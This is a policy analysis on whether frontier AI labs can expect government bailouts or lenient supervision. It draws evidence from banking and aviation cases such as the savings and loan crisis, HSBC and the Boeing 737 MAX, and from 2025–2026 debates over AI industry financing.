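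In Cordella and colleagues' model, a bank financed entirely by shares takes the right amount of care because its owners bear all the losses. This would not hold for an AI lab, since most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the company.

Investors may also be slower to expect rescues outside finance. Hett and Schmidt measured market discipline by how closely the value of a firm's debt followed the value of its shares. They found that discipline weakened for financial firms after the government helped Bear Stearns in 2008 and almost disappeared after Lehman's failure, with no comparable change for other companies. Bank rescues alone would probably not convince investors that the state will save an AI lab, so they would need some sign that the state considers the lab about as important as the banks it rescued.

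Researchers cannot apply the effect sizes found in banking to AI labs. Banks make thousands of loans, and some go bad every year, so researchers can see fairly quickly whether a bank has become less careful. An AI lab could neglect the risk of a catastrophe for years without any visible loss. If an expected rescue raised the annual chance of a catastrophe by half, from 0.02 to 0.03 percent, nobody could detect the change by counting accidents.

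Franchise value may also work differently for AI labs. In Keeley's account, a bank could protect its future profits by avoiding unnecessary risks because it faced little competition. A leading AI lab may expect enormous future profits, which it could lose either in a disaster or by falling behind a rival. It would then have a reason to hurry as well as a reason to avoid accidents.

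## Evidence that lenient supervision increases risk

Most of the evidence on lenient supervision also comes from banking. The most expensive American case involved savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and made home loans. Regulators let hundreds of them stay open after they became insolvent. Later studies have tried to separate the effect of supervision from other causes of bank losses. Most measure what happens when supervisors do less, and only a few come close to measuring what firms do when they expect leniency.

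### The savings and loan crisis

Like other savings banks, thrifts lost heavily when interest rates soared around 1980. According to the FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, 415 thrifts with $220 billion in assets were insolvent by the end of 1982 if goodwill and other intangible assets are excluded. Closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, but their federal insurer had only $6.3 billion.

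The Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which regulated thrifts, relaxed its standards for financial soundness. Between 1980 and 1982 it lowered the capital requirement from 5 to 3 percent of insured deposits. It let a thrift that sold mortgages at a loss spread the loss over ten years and count the part not yet written off as an asset. A healthy thrift that took over an insolvent one could record the shortfall as goodwill and write it off over as long as 40 years. By the end of 1983, goodwill equaled two-thirds of the industry's capital as the board measured it.

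Many officials believed that the insolvencies existed only on paper and would disappear when interest rates fell. Rates did fall, and the industry returned to profit in 1983, but the number of insolvent thrifts rose to 705 by 1985.

In *The S&L Insurance Mess* (1989), the economist Edward Kane called these thrifts zombies because only government deposit guarantees kept them alive. Their owners had already lost their investment, so they had a strong incentive to gamble. For example, a thrift that owes $100 million and has assets worth $95 million could put money into a property development that has a one-in-five chance of gaining $15 million and will otherwise lose $10 million.

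| | Owners | Deposit insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator closes the thrift now | Get nothing | Loses $5 million |
| Development succeeds | Keep $10 million | Loses nothing |
| Development fails | Get nothing | Loses $15 million |
| Average result of the gamble | Gain $2 million | Loses $12 million |

The development loses $5 million on average, but the owners still favour it because the insurer bears all the losses. Owners with $20 million of their own money in the thrift would turn it down. Kane argued that zombie thrifts also hurt healthy ones by bidding up the interest rates they had to pay on deposits.

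Kane put much of the blame on officials' incentives. An official who closed a thrift had to acknowledge the loss immediately, while one who waited could hope to leave office before it came to light. The FDIC's historians report that the thrift regulator was also short of enforcement lawyers. It generally had only five until 1984, so it pursued only its strongest cases and compromised on many of those.

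*The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*, by Curry and Shibut, puts the final cost of the 1,043 thrifts that the government closed or otherwise dealt with between 1986 and 1995 at $152.9 billion, of which taxpayers paid $123.8 billion. Delay does not account for the whole increase from $25 billion. The paper lists it as one of ten causes, along with deregulation that let thrifts make riskier loans, regional slumps and a 1986 tax change that hurt commercial property. Deposit insurance also helped keep insolvent thrifts open, so the crisis shows how much damage insurance and leniency can do together, but not how much of it leniency caused.

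### Thrifts that lost their supervisors

An office move during the crisis provides a cleaner test. In September 1983, the regional office that supervised thrifts in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned rather than relocate, leaving two field supervisors for almost 500 thrifts. Normal supervision did not return until early 1986, when the other regions lent 250 staff for six weeks of intensive inspections.

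*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) compared the region's federally chartered thrifts with those in the rest of the country. Both groups had the same deposit insurance and followed the same federal rules, so the main difference was that the region's thrifts had lost most of their supervisors.

The unsupervised thrifts moved into commercial property, construction loans and similar investments. By the end of 1985, the share of their assets in these investments was about seven percentage points higher than if they had followed the national pattern. They also grew 15 to 21 percent faster than other thrifts. Their reported capital ratios improved slightly, but only because they used more accounting devices such as goodwill. Without those, their capital fell by about one percent of assets. The shift into risky property stopped when the extra supervisors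 arrived.

The region's dependence on oil does not seem to explain this, because thrifts in Arkansas, which produced little oil, also took more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri, which had a different supervisor. Commercial banks in the region, which answered to other agencies, showed no such change. Thrifts with plenty of capital increased their risk as much as those with little, so desperate owners gambling with insolvent thrifts cannot be the whole explanation.

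Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the lapse caused about 24 additional failures, at a cost of $5.4 billion. The estimate is rough because they inferred it from how similar investments affected failures in other regions. As a share of the failed thrift's assets, failures in the region also cost at least 30 percentage points more than failures elsewhere, partly because regulators took longer to close insolvent thrifts.

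This study measures the effect of reduced supervision, not expected leniency. The two remaining supervisors could not visit 500 thrifts, but they had not decided to be lenient. The effect on incentives is similar, though. In the simple model of a lab's safety spending, a regulator that loses half its ability to catch dangerous models weakens the lab's incentive as much as one that spares half of those it catches. The Dallas episode is therefore good indirect evidence about leniency, as long as firms notice leniency as readily as the thrifts noticed the lack of visits.

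### Strict and lenient examiners at the same bank

Comparing banks under strict supervisors with banks under lenient ones can be misleading, because American banks can partly choose their supervisor. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, avoided this problem by studying banks that could not choose who examined them next. Since the mid-1990s, federal and state examiners have taken turns at many state-chartered banks, switching every 12 or 18 months. Both apply the same rules and rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5.

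Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners were almost twice as likely as state examiners to lower a bank's rating, and state examiners often raised it again afterwards. The gap was widest in the rating for management, which depends most on an examiner's judgment. When it was the federal examiners' turn, banks held more capital, reported more bad loans and earned lower profits, but they did not lend noticeably less.

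The study measures actual leniency, since the rules stayed the same while the examiners' strictness varied. It also provides limited evidence about expectations. Banks began to report more bad loans and lower profits in the two quarters before federal examiners were due, so some were preparing for stricter examiners. Agarwal and colleagues regard this partly as window-dressing and note that banks had little time to do more. A firm that expected lenient treatment for years could make much larger changes.

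States with more lenient regulators had more bank failures, and their banks had repaid less of the bailout money they received after 2008. Individual banks were also more likely to end up in serious trouble if state examiners had rated them much more favorably than federal examiners had. A one-standard-deviation increase in the gap between the two ratings was associated with a 40 percent higher likelihood of later distress. Agarwal and colleagues do not claim to have proved that leniency caused the distress. Federal examiners may have been better at spotting banks that were already in decline.

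State examiners were most lenient where unemployment was high, which suggests they worried about the local economy. Examiners with smaller budgets and less training were also more lenient. The researchers found no sign that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them.

### More attention for the largest banks

Supervisors can scrutinize important banks more closely, even though a large bank might expect gentler treatment because its supervisors depend on its success. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) used confidential timesheets from 2006 to 2014 to study how Federal Reserve supervisors divided their time. It found that they spent more than twice as many hours on roughly the top five banks in each of the 12 Federal Reserve districts as the banks' size, complexity and condition would predict. A bank's rank depends partly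 on its location, because the district boundaries have not changed since they were drawn a century ago. A bank in the top five in the St. Louis district might be only the twentieth largest if its headquarters were in New York.

They then matched these banks with similar ones that ranked lower in other districts. The share of loans in default was 15 to 25 percent lower at the closely watched banks, and their earnings were steadier, especially in downturns. A 20 percent increase in supervisors' hours was associated with a 9 to 10 percent fall in the volatility of earnings. A fall of that size improves a bank's safety about as much as an extra 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital. The closely watched banks were no less profitable and did not grow noticeably more slowly.

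A supervisor could spend many hours at a bank without penalising it, so hours measure attention rather than strictness. Hirtle and colleagues could not observe the quality of supervision, and they acknowledge that the leading bank in a district may have a more valuable franchise to protect. Even so, the result weakens one common argument for leniency, that closer supervision must reduce growth.

### Announced leniency in India

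In August 2008 the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, announced that banks could treat some overdue loans as if they were still sound. Normally, a bank had to set aside 10 percent of a loan's value once the borrower fell behind. Under the new policy, it could label the loan "restructured" and set aside no more than 1 percent. The Reserve Bank meant to help healthy companies that were short of cash during the financial crisis, but it gave no precise test for identifying them, so the banks decided which companies qualified.

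In *The Unholy Trinity*, Chari, Jain and Kulkarni (2022) matched about 8,300 companies with their main banks between 2006 and 2016. They classed a company as a zombie if it had substantial debts but paid a lower interest rate than the leading state-owned bank charged its best customers. After the announcement, lending to zombies relative to healthier companies rose by about 6 percent at government-owned banks and fell by about 21 percent at private banks. Banks with many zombie customers lent less to healthy companies.

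The Reserve Bank announced in May 2013 that it would end the policy in 2015, but lending to zombies had not returned to its earlier pattern by early 2016. India's banks went from having the lowest share of bad loans in the G20 before the crisis to having the highest, 11 percent, by 2018.

Of the four studies, this one comes closest to measuring expected leniency. The banks knew from an official announcement what they would be allowed to do, and could plan around it for years. However, private banks received the same leniency and cut their lending to zombie firms. Ownership probably explains the difference between them and the government-owned banks. The government would have had to put new money into its own banks if they admitted their losses, so it had a reason to prefer that they hide them. Those banks could also expect the government to support them if the loans went bad. Leniency seems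 to have done the most harm where a rescue was also likely.

The definition of a zombie borrower is also broad. About four in ten borrowers met it even at banks with relatively few zombies. Two narrower definitions gave similar results, but a third produced estimates too imprecise to be conclusive.

### HSBC and the fear of prosecution

In these studies, supervisors were lenient because they lacked staff, worried about local jobs, or answered to a government that owned the banks. Supervisors may also be lenient because they think a firm is too important to punish.

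In December 2012 the British bank HSBC admitted that it had failed to guard against money laundering and had broken American sanctions. Drug traffickers, including Mexico's Sinaloa cartel, had moved at least $881 million through its American bank. HSBC paid about $1.9 billion, less than a tenth of its pre-tax profit that year, and accepted an outside monitor. In return, the US Justice Department signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which it would drop the criminal charges after five years if the bank reformed.

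A 2016 report by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, *Too Big to Jail*, described how the department reached that decision. Britain's financial regulator warned of a global financial disaster, and George Osborne, then Britain's finance minister, wrote to his American counterparts about the danger to financial stability. A conviction could have led regulators to revoke the bank's American charter. The department's money-laundering specialists recommended prosecution, but its leaders overruled them. The report came from political opponents of the administration, but it relied largely on internal Treasury records. Eric Holder, the attorney general, also told the Senate in 2013 that the size of some banks made them difficult to prosecute, although he later denied that any bank was too big to jail.

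HSBC's deferred prosecution agreement came after the offence, so it worked more like a small bailout, though it also required the bank to change its practices under a monitor's supervision. The more serious leniency came earlier. A 2012 Senate investigation found that the bank's main American supervisor had identified more than 80 problems with its anti-money-laundering controls over several years before taking formal action. During that time, HSBC could reasonably conclude that ignoring a warning would have few consequences. Nobody has shown that the bank was careless because it thought itself too important to prosecute, but other large banks could conclude from the outcome that they are.

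### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing is the only American manufacturer of large airliners and a major supplier to the armed forces. Two of its new 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor led software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

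The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft, but Boeing employees did much of the work. American law lets the agency delegate checks to a manufacturer's staff, who act on the agency's behalf while the manufacturer pays them. About 1,500 people at Boeing had this role, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. Delegation makes sense because the company's engineers know the aircraft best and the agency could not afford to employ enough of its own. But it also means that people must look for faults in their employer's product when a delay could cost that employer billions.

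The House Transportation Committee's investigation, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), found that some of the Boeing employees authorized to act on the FAA's behalf had failed to pass on safety concerns to the agency. It also described cases, some involving other Boeing aircraft, in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected.

Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and two of its pilots misled the FAA officials who decided how much training airline pilots would need. Boeing wanted to avoid expensive simulator training. A company that was sure of leniency would have had no need to hide anything, so Boeing was not simply relying on a lenient regulator. The certification failure resembles the Dallas episode more than deliberate forbearance, because the FAA could not see enough of what it was supposed to supervise.

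After the first crash, the FAA told pilots how to respond if the software misfired. In December 2018, its analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nothing else changed. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair, because it considered the risk acceptable for a few months. People still dispute whether the agency's own standards required it to ground the fleet, and therefore whether this was forbearance. Either way, grounding the aircraft that December would have saved the 157 people who died in Ethiopia, so the regulator's decision was enough to allow this harm without any change in Boeing's behaviour.

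China grounded the aircraft within a day of the second crash, the European Union a day later, and the United States a day after that. The U.S. grounding lasted 20 months. The grounding cost Boeing about $20 billion, far more than the $244 million criminal penalty it agreed to pay in 2021. That penalty was part of a $2.5 billion settlement, most of which went to airlines as compensation, with $500 million for the families of the dead.

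Boeing's settlement was another deferred prosecution agreement. One reason prosecutors gave was that the misconduct was not widespread and had not involved senior managers. They did not say that Boeing was too important to convict. In 2024 the Justice Department decided Boeing had broken the agreement, but it later asked a court to dismiss the case, and a judge did so in November 2025. Victims' families saw this as special treatment for an indispensable company. The public record supports that suspicion less directly than in the HSBC case, where officials wrote down their fears about the financial system.

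### When leniency brings problems to light

A good argument for some leniency is that a regulator often depends on firms and their employees to tell it what has gone wrong, and those firms and employees will say less if every report leads to punishment or closure.

Aviation provides the best-known example. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction and descended too early, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake a few weeks before, but the warning had not reached the crew that crashed. The FAA responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has operated since 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send their reports to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes their names before sharing what it has learned.

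A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or pilots who committed another violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation. The reporting system has collected more than two million reports, and pilots would probably not have filed many of them if they had expected to lose their licences.

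*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that a regulator can reduce fines for violators who report themselves without weakening deterrence much. If a regulator catches 40 percent of violators and fines them $10 million, the expected fine for a violation is $4 million. If the fine for those who report themselves were slightly less than $4 million, violators would have reason to come forward, deterrence would barely fall, and the regulator would need fewer investigators.

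The aviation system is lenient toward people who report a problem, which is different from letting them carry on despite it. It may spare the pilot who reports a faulty instrument, but it doesn't promise that the aircraft will keep flying with the fault. The thrift regulators and the Reserve Bank of India did roughly the opposite. They let firms continue the dangerous activity, and this did not make the firms more candid. Thrifts used accounting devices to disguise their weakness, and Indian banks relabelled their bad loans. At the American banks with alternating examiners, more bad loans appeared in the accounts during the stricter examiners' turns. Agarwal and colleagues considered whether the lenient examiners might be gathering information that banks would hide from strict ones, but thought this unlikely, partly because state examiners became more lenient in bad times, when accurate information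 mattered most.

Separating the two kinds of leniency is harder when a firm would lose more from stopping than from any fine. Suppose a lab discovers that one of its released models can help people make a pathogen. Withdrawing the model would cost $50 billion, and there is a 40 percent chance that the regulator would find the problem on its own, order the withdrawal and impose a $10 billion fine. Staying silent would cost the lab $24 billion on average, leaving aside the risk of an accident. Reporting would cost it $50 billion even if the regulator waived the fine, so a lab that cared only about money would stay silent.

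The regulator could promise not to order a withdrawal, but then it would learn about the danger without removing it. It could instead raise the fine for concealment, which in this example would have to exceed $75 billion to make reporting cheaper. Or it could order only narrower restrictions, such as blocking biology questions and limiting access to verified users. If these cost $20 billion, the lab would do better to report, but this approach works only if the restrictions remove most of the danger.

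A regulator could also offer leniency to individuals, as the aviation system does. An engineer who tells the regulator about a dangerous model does not bear the $50 billion cost of withdrawing it. Protecting that engineer from dismissal and prosecution would make them more likely to report, and the regulator could still stop the lab.

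## Whether AI labs can expect to be rescued

Lenders to banks could judge the chances of a rescue from how the government had treated earlier bank failures. Investors in AI have no such record because no frontier lab has failed yet. They have to rely on what officials and executives say, and on estimates of how much damage a failure would do.

### The backstop episode

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the government could help pay for AI infrastructure by offering a guarantee. The guarantee would "drop the cost of the financing", she said, and let the company borrow more. Common Dreams reported that she replied "Exactly" when the interviewer asked if she meant a federal backstop for investment in chips.

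A loan guarantee moves the lender's risk to taxpayers. In a made-up example, the owners of a $10 billion data centre borrow $6 billion at 9 percent interest and put in the other $4 billion. With a federal guarantee, lenders might offer $8 billion at 5 percent. The owners would then pay $400 million a year in interest instead of $540 million, and would risk only $2 billion of their own. If the project failed and the building sold for $3 billion, the owners would lose their $2 billion and taxpayers would lose $5 billion.

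Friar withdrew the remark that evening. Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* quotes her post, in which she denied that OpenAI wanted a backstop for its infrastructure and said the word "backstop" had "muddied the point".

The next day David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. According to Quartz, he wrote that the country had at least five major frontier labs and that "If one fails, others will take its place." Sam Altman then posted a denial, which CIOL's *Let the market decide* (2025) quotes. He wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres, and that "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail". He said the company had discussed loan guarantees only for American chip factories. On November 7 unnamed officials said that a backstop was not under consideration, according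 to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

In a November 18 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Elizabeth Warren suggested that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy so that the government would have "no choice but to step in". She pointed out that OpenAI had asked the White House for loan guarantees and tax credits as recently as October 27.

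In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, Leicht thinks critics misread some reasonable proposals for chip manufacturing as requests for a bailout. But Leicht also argues that OpenAI gains from merely seeming too big to fail. Investors and foreign governments are more willing to sign deals with a company they think the state will protect, and officials are more reluctant to withdraw their support. Some American banks took more risk after being approved for bailout money they never collected, which shows that such an impression can matter. On this view, Friar's remark hurt OpenAI because it forced the White House to deny something that was more useful to the company when left vague.

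### Whether the labs would fail together

Sacks ruled out a bailout for the whole industry, but the reason he gave applies only to the failure of a single lab. If OpenAI went bankrupt because its customers left for Anthropic and Google, the country would still have leading AI companies, so a government refusal to rescue OpenAI would be believable.

The number of labs matters much less if they depend on the same investors. Suppose each of five labs has a 10 percent chance of failing. If their failures were independent, the chance of all five failing would be 1 in 100,000, but if they could fail only through a funding collapse that ruined them all, it would be 1 in 10.

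Several sources raise the concern that one large AI company's failure could spread to others. Leicht finds it hard to see how OpenAI could fail and the rest of the industry survive, because so many companies have deals with it and investors treat it as almost synonymous with AI. The American Prospect's *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* (2026) argues that the major AI companies lend to one another, so one bankruptcy could leave all of them short of cash. *Protect the Public from AI Data Center-Fueled Economic Collapse*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, warns that a few buyers account for much of the market, and that circular deals, in which a supplier may finance its own customer, could spread losses.

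Google would probably survive because its advertising business is large and profitable. This partly supports Sacks's argument, but a government that relied on one or two rich survivors might have to let them buy the failed labs. Matthew Scherer, of the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, would call such purchases a bailout too. The Capitol Forum's *The AI Bubble, Financial Risk* (2026), a transcript of a call with Scherer, gives the example of US airlines. The government openly supported them after the September 2001 attacks, and when that wasn't enough, regulators let them merge.

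In a later post that November, Sacks himself wrote that AI-related investment accounted for half of economic growth and that a reversal "would risk recession". He said he was puzzled that anyone took this as support for a bailout. Still, this kind of danger has led governments to break promises not to bail companies out before. The American Prospect also recalls that Sacks was among those who pressed the government to protect depositors at Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. The government did so, even though the bank had been on nobody's list of systemically important institutions, as a guest on Tech Policy Press' *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* remarked.

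When there are several labs, the government can therefore credibly refuse to rescue one that is losing to its rivals. But having several labs does little to make a refusal credible if they all run out of money at once.

### Money, jobs and national security

The sums involved are large enough to worry a government. In November 2025, according to Reuters, OpenAI expected to end the year with annualized revenue of just over $20 billion and was considering about $1.4 trillion of commitments over eight years. Those commitments would average $175 billion a year, almost nine times its revenue at the time. Revenue has since grown quickly. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion a year by July 2026.

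Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, with a base offering of 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion. It was the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press (*Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The first day's closing price valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. The shares fell below $83 within a week, but by December 4 they were about 45 percent above that price, according to *Fortune*.

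Selling shares makes a lab less likely to need a rescue, because the lab never has to repay shareholders and a fall in the share price doesn't bankrupt it. But once the public can buy the shares, more voters lose money when the price falls. Scherer estimated in May 2026 that eight technology companies heavily invested in AI already made up between a third and 40 percent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

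Debt is the more immediate danger. Scherer expects many data-centre loans to fall due around 2029 and 2030, but the data centres' chips may be productive for only two or three years, or at most five or six. Scherer also doubts that language models will ever earn back the money spent on them, although the labs' revenue growth has weakened the case for that doubt. But even a useful technology can ruin the people who finance it. The railways changed the American economy, yet investors built far more track in the 1870s than anyone could use at the time, and a long depression followed.

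The government might also rescue a lab to protect national security. Leicht compares this to 1971, when the government rescued the aircraft maker Lockheed because the armed forces needed it. Political connections could also make a rescue more likely. *No More Bailouts*, from PERI, an economics institute at the University of Massachusetts, predicts that the Trump family's involvement in AI and cryptocurrency makes bailouts of both industries "much more likely".

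There are good reasons to doubt that the government would rescue AI labs. AI companies are unpopular, and politicians remember how angry voters were about the 2008 bank bailouts. Both the White House and Congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat on the left of her party, firmly opposed a rescue. But Senator Ron Wyden told Quartz that he would not agree to one unless vigorous oversight was in place beforehand.

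Labs also employ few people. General Motors had about 242,000 workers in 2008, more than Nvidia and Alphabet, Google's parent company, have combined. Leicht adds that a crash would undermine the strategic case for a rescue, since voters would ask why such an important technology had failed to earn the money its makers promised.

If a lab failed, its researchers could find other jobs, and another company could buy and use its data centres. Much of the planned spending is on buildings and chips that do not exist yet, so cancelling it would destroy little. Leicht is right that a data centre is easier to reuse than a car factory, but its chips lose value quickly, so a buyer would have to take over before they became obsolete.

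AI labs differ from banks most importantly in that people do not keep their wages in them. In *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, Albergotti (2025) sees no parallel between banks and companies in the technology industry, where failure is normal. Scherer argues that even Apple or Nvidia could go through Chapter 11, the American procedure that lets a company keep operating while a court settles its debts. A hospital or an army that relied on a lab's models would have more to lose from an interruption in service than this comparison suggests. But Chapter 11 could keep the service running if someone paid for the electricity and the staff, which the government could do without saving the shareholders.

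### Who would be saved

A rescue of "AI" could mean at least four things, and only some of them would help the people who decide how much a lab spends on safety. These are mainly its executives, directors and senior researchers, many of whom own shares in the lab.

| What the state saves | How it might do so | What the lab's decision-makers would keep |
|---|---|---|
| The lab as a company | Lend it money or buy new shares | Part of their shares, and perhaps their jobs |
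| Data-centre lenders | Guarantee loans or buy bad debt | Nothing directly, though the lab could borrow more cheaply beforehand |
| Chip suppliers | Guarantee loans for factories or order chips | Nothing directly, though the lab might get more chips |
| The models | Take over the lab or pay for it to operate in bankruptcy | Perhaps their work, but not their shares |

Only the first kind clearly makes failure less costly for the people in charge. The guarantee that Friar described would mostly protect lenders. It could still encourage a lab to build faster, because the owners would put up less of the money, as in the data-centre example. It is less clear whether it would also make them careless about dangerous models, because cheap guaranteed debt can lead borrowers to take more risk or less, as it does with banks.

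Lenders probably have the best chance of being rescued, since the 2008 rescues protected creditors far better than shareholders. If an AI crash threatened banks or insurers, the government would have a strong reason to protect creditors again, but it could still let the labs' shareholders lose everything. If safety decisions depend mainly on what shareholders and managers stand to lose, such a rescue would distort those decisions much less than its cost might suggest.

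### Proposals for a crash

In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a 2026 report for the Open Markets Institute, Scherer wants the government to prepare to refuse bailouts. He borrows a distinction that the law professor Cheryl Block drew after the savings and loan rescues. An overt bailout gives a company money or a guarantee, while a covert one helps it by relaxing the usual rules, as regulators did for the airlines.

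Scherer would let technology companies go bankrupt and use public money to keep the rest of the economy working. If the companies' losses reached the financial system, regulators could use the powers that Congress created in 2010 to wind up large financial firms. If that was too slow, Scherer suggests "speed bankruptcy", which the economist Joseph Stiglitz and others have supported. Shareholders would lose their stake overnight, and bondholders would become the owners. The company would continue with much less debt, and its lenders would bear losses that taxpayers might otherwise pay.

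This plan would preserve the owners' reasons to avoid failure. Its weak point is that officials must decide which lenders the economy cannot do without. If a large insurer held data-centre debt, saving the insurer could mean saving the lenders after all.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue in an August 2026 essay, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, that the companies could be valuable to the public even if they never made a profit. Under their proposal, the government would run the companies' research like that of a national laboratory and their computing like a water or electricity utility. Executives and investors would get no golden parachute, and researchers' pay would be brought into line with the civil service.

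If an AI lab were nationalised, its shareholders would fare no better than in a bankruptcy, and its founders would lose control of the research. Nationalisation goes much further than the government stakes that Deutscher (2026) discussed in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*, because a government that takes a stake leaves the other owners in place.

New Consensus, a policy group, proposes turning failed AI and computing companies into public utilities if the economy depends on them, and funding this with levies on the industry. This would spare taxpayers, but careful labs would help pay for the failures of careless ones.

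### The permitting law

In November 2026 debate turned to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, an energy and construction bill that speeds up permits for power lines, pipelines and solar farms, narrows environmental reviews and limits lawsuits. Blum (2026) explains in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* that the bill matters to AI because a shortage of power is the main obstacle to new data centres. The Senate passed it by 62 to 33 and the House by 249 to 176. President Trump signed it on December 3, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026).

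The *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (AI Now Institute, 2026) called the bill a "backdoor bailout" and objected that it would override local, state and tribal powers over data centres and expand construction in return for token protection for electricity customers. *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026) acknowledged that the bill's text did not charge taxpayers for a rescue, but saw it as a covert bailout that would shelter the industry from market discipline.

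Supporters replied that the bill would make data centres pay more. The bill tells federal regulators to charge large data centres for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) reports an estimate from the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who co-wrote the bill, that data centres could contribute about $55 billion towards transmission over ten years, about $35 billion more than under existing policy. Renewable energy companies and labour unions also backed the bill, for reasons that had little to do with AI.

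The critics use "bailout" broadly. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* counts tax credits, government contracts and help with exports as bailouts. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026, Sarah Myers West of the same institute said a bailout was "arguably already underway" (West, 2026). These measures make AI companies more profitable, and some may be a poor use of public money. But if a data centre built with a faster permit stood empty, its owners and lenders would still bear the loss, so the permitting law is better described as help with construction than as protection from failure.

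Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer also criticise a policy that could do more to bring about a rescue. In August 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission signalled that it was exempting some data-centre debt from important rules, which they argue makes it easier to package risky loans and sell them throughout the financial system. The more widely such debt spreads, the more damage a default would do, and the harder it would be for a government to refuse to help the lenders.

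On November 20, the Revolving Door Project asked Democrats to reject public funds for the AI industry under any circumstances (*RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout*, 2026). A party that made this promise would find it harder to keep if the labs became insolvent.

### Rescue after an accident

Almost all of this debate is about a market collapse. Friar discussed the cost of loans, and Sacks discussed labs that could replace one another. Schneier and Sanders propose nationalising companies that investors have abandoned. Scherer, the Open Markets fellow, titled another essay *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*. No American official appears to have promised to rescue a lab from the cost of an accident it caused.

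Altman has come closer than other lab leaders to predicting such help. Three weeks before Friar's remark, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether the government would end up insuring AI companies as it does nuclear plants. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman answered that AI's economic impact would probably make the government the "insurer of last resort", as it had been in financial crises, but that he did not want it to write the labs' insurance policies. According to CIOL, Altman also accepted this role for the government in his November post, in the case of a catastrophe that only a government could handle, such as a vast cyberattack using AI.

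Neither statement says that the government would pay a lab's damages, save its shareholders or excuse it from paying for emergency work. Trout's prediction that the state could not refuse help after a major AI disaster is more direct, but that help might not go to the lab.

The closest thing to an official offer of rescue came on November 12, 2026, when the White House urged federal agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer say this would protect AI developers from damages when their models break into other companies' systems. The White House presented it as an update to ageing rules. If agencies adopt such limits, a lab could pay less for an accident even if it was never close to bankruptcy. But the request covers only cybersecurity incidents and does not commit the government to pay for anything.

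Private insurance may become harder to find, which would leave victims with more of the losses and put more pressure on the state to help them. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warns that insurers are pulling back from AI risks.

An accident could also cause the market collapse that people are debating. If one lab's model did enormous damage, investors might sell shares in every lab and stop lending for data centres. The government might then step in to prevent a recession. The owners of the lab responsible would have the weakest claim to that help, because the government could protect the lenders, the other labs and the model's users without rescuing the owners.

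## Whether AI labs can expect not to be restrained

In June 2026 the United States imposed controls that led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, then lifted the controls 18 days later. Investors have therefore seen the government restrain an AI lab, though they can still only guess whether it would rescue one. Before June 2026, labs had good reasons to expect that the federal government would not interfere with a release, and several of those reasons still hold.

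### Reasons to expect leniency

In 2023 President Joe Biden signed an order that required AI developers to share some information with the federal government. President Donald Trump scrapped it on his first day back in office, NOTUS reported. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes the administration's first year as a systematic dismantling of Biden's work on AI safety.

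Officials became more worried in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic showed that its Claude Mythos model could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into an attack. The White House drafted an order inviting labs to let the government examine such models before release. Trump was due to sign it on May 21 in front of technology executives, but cancelled the signing because he disliked the text. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*, he told reporters that the United States was leading China and he would do nothing to get in the way of that lead.

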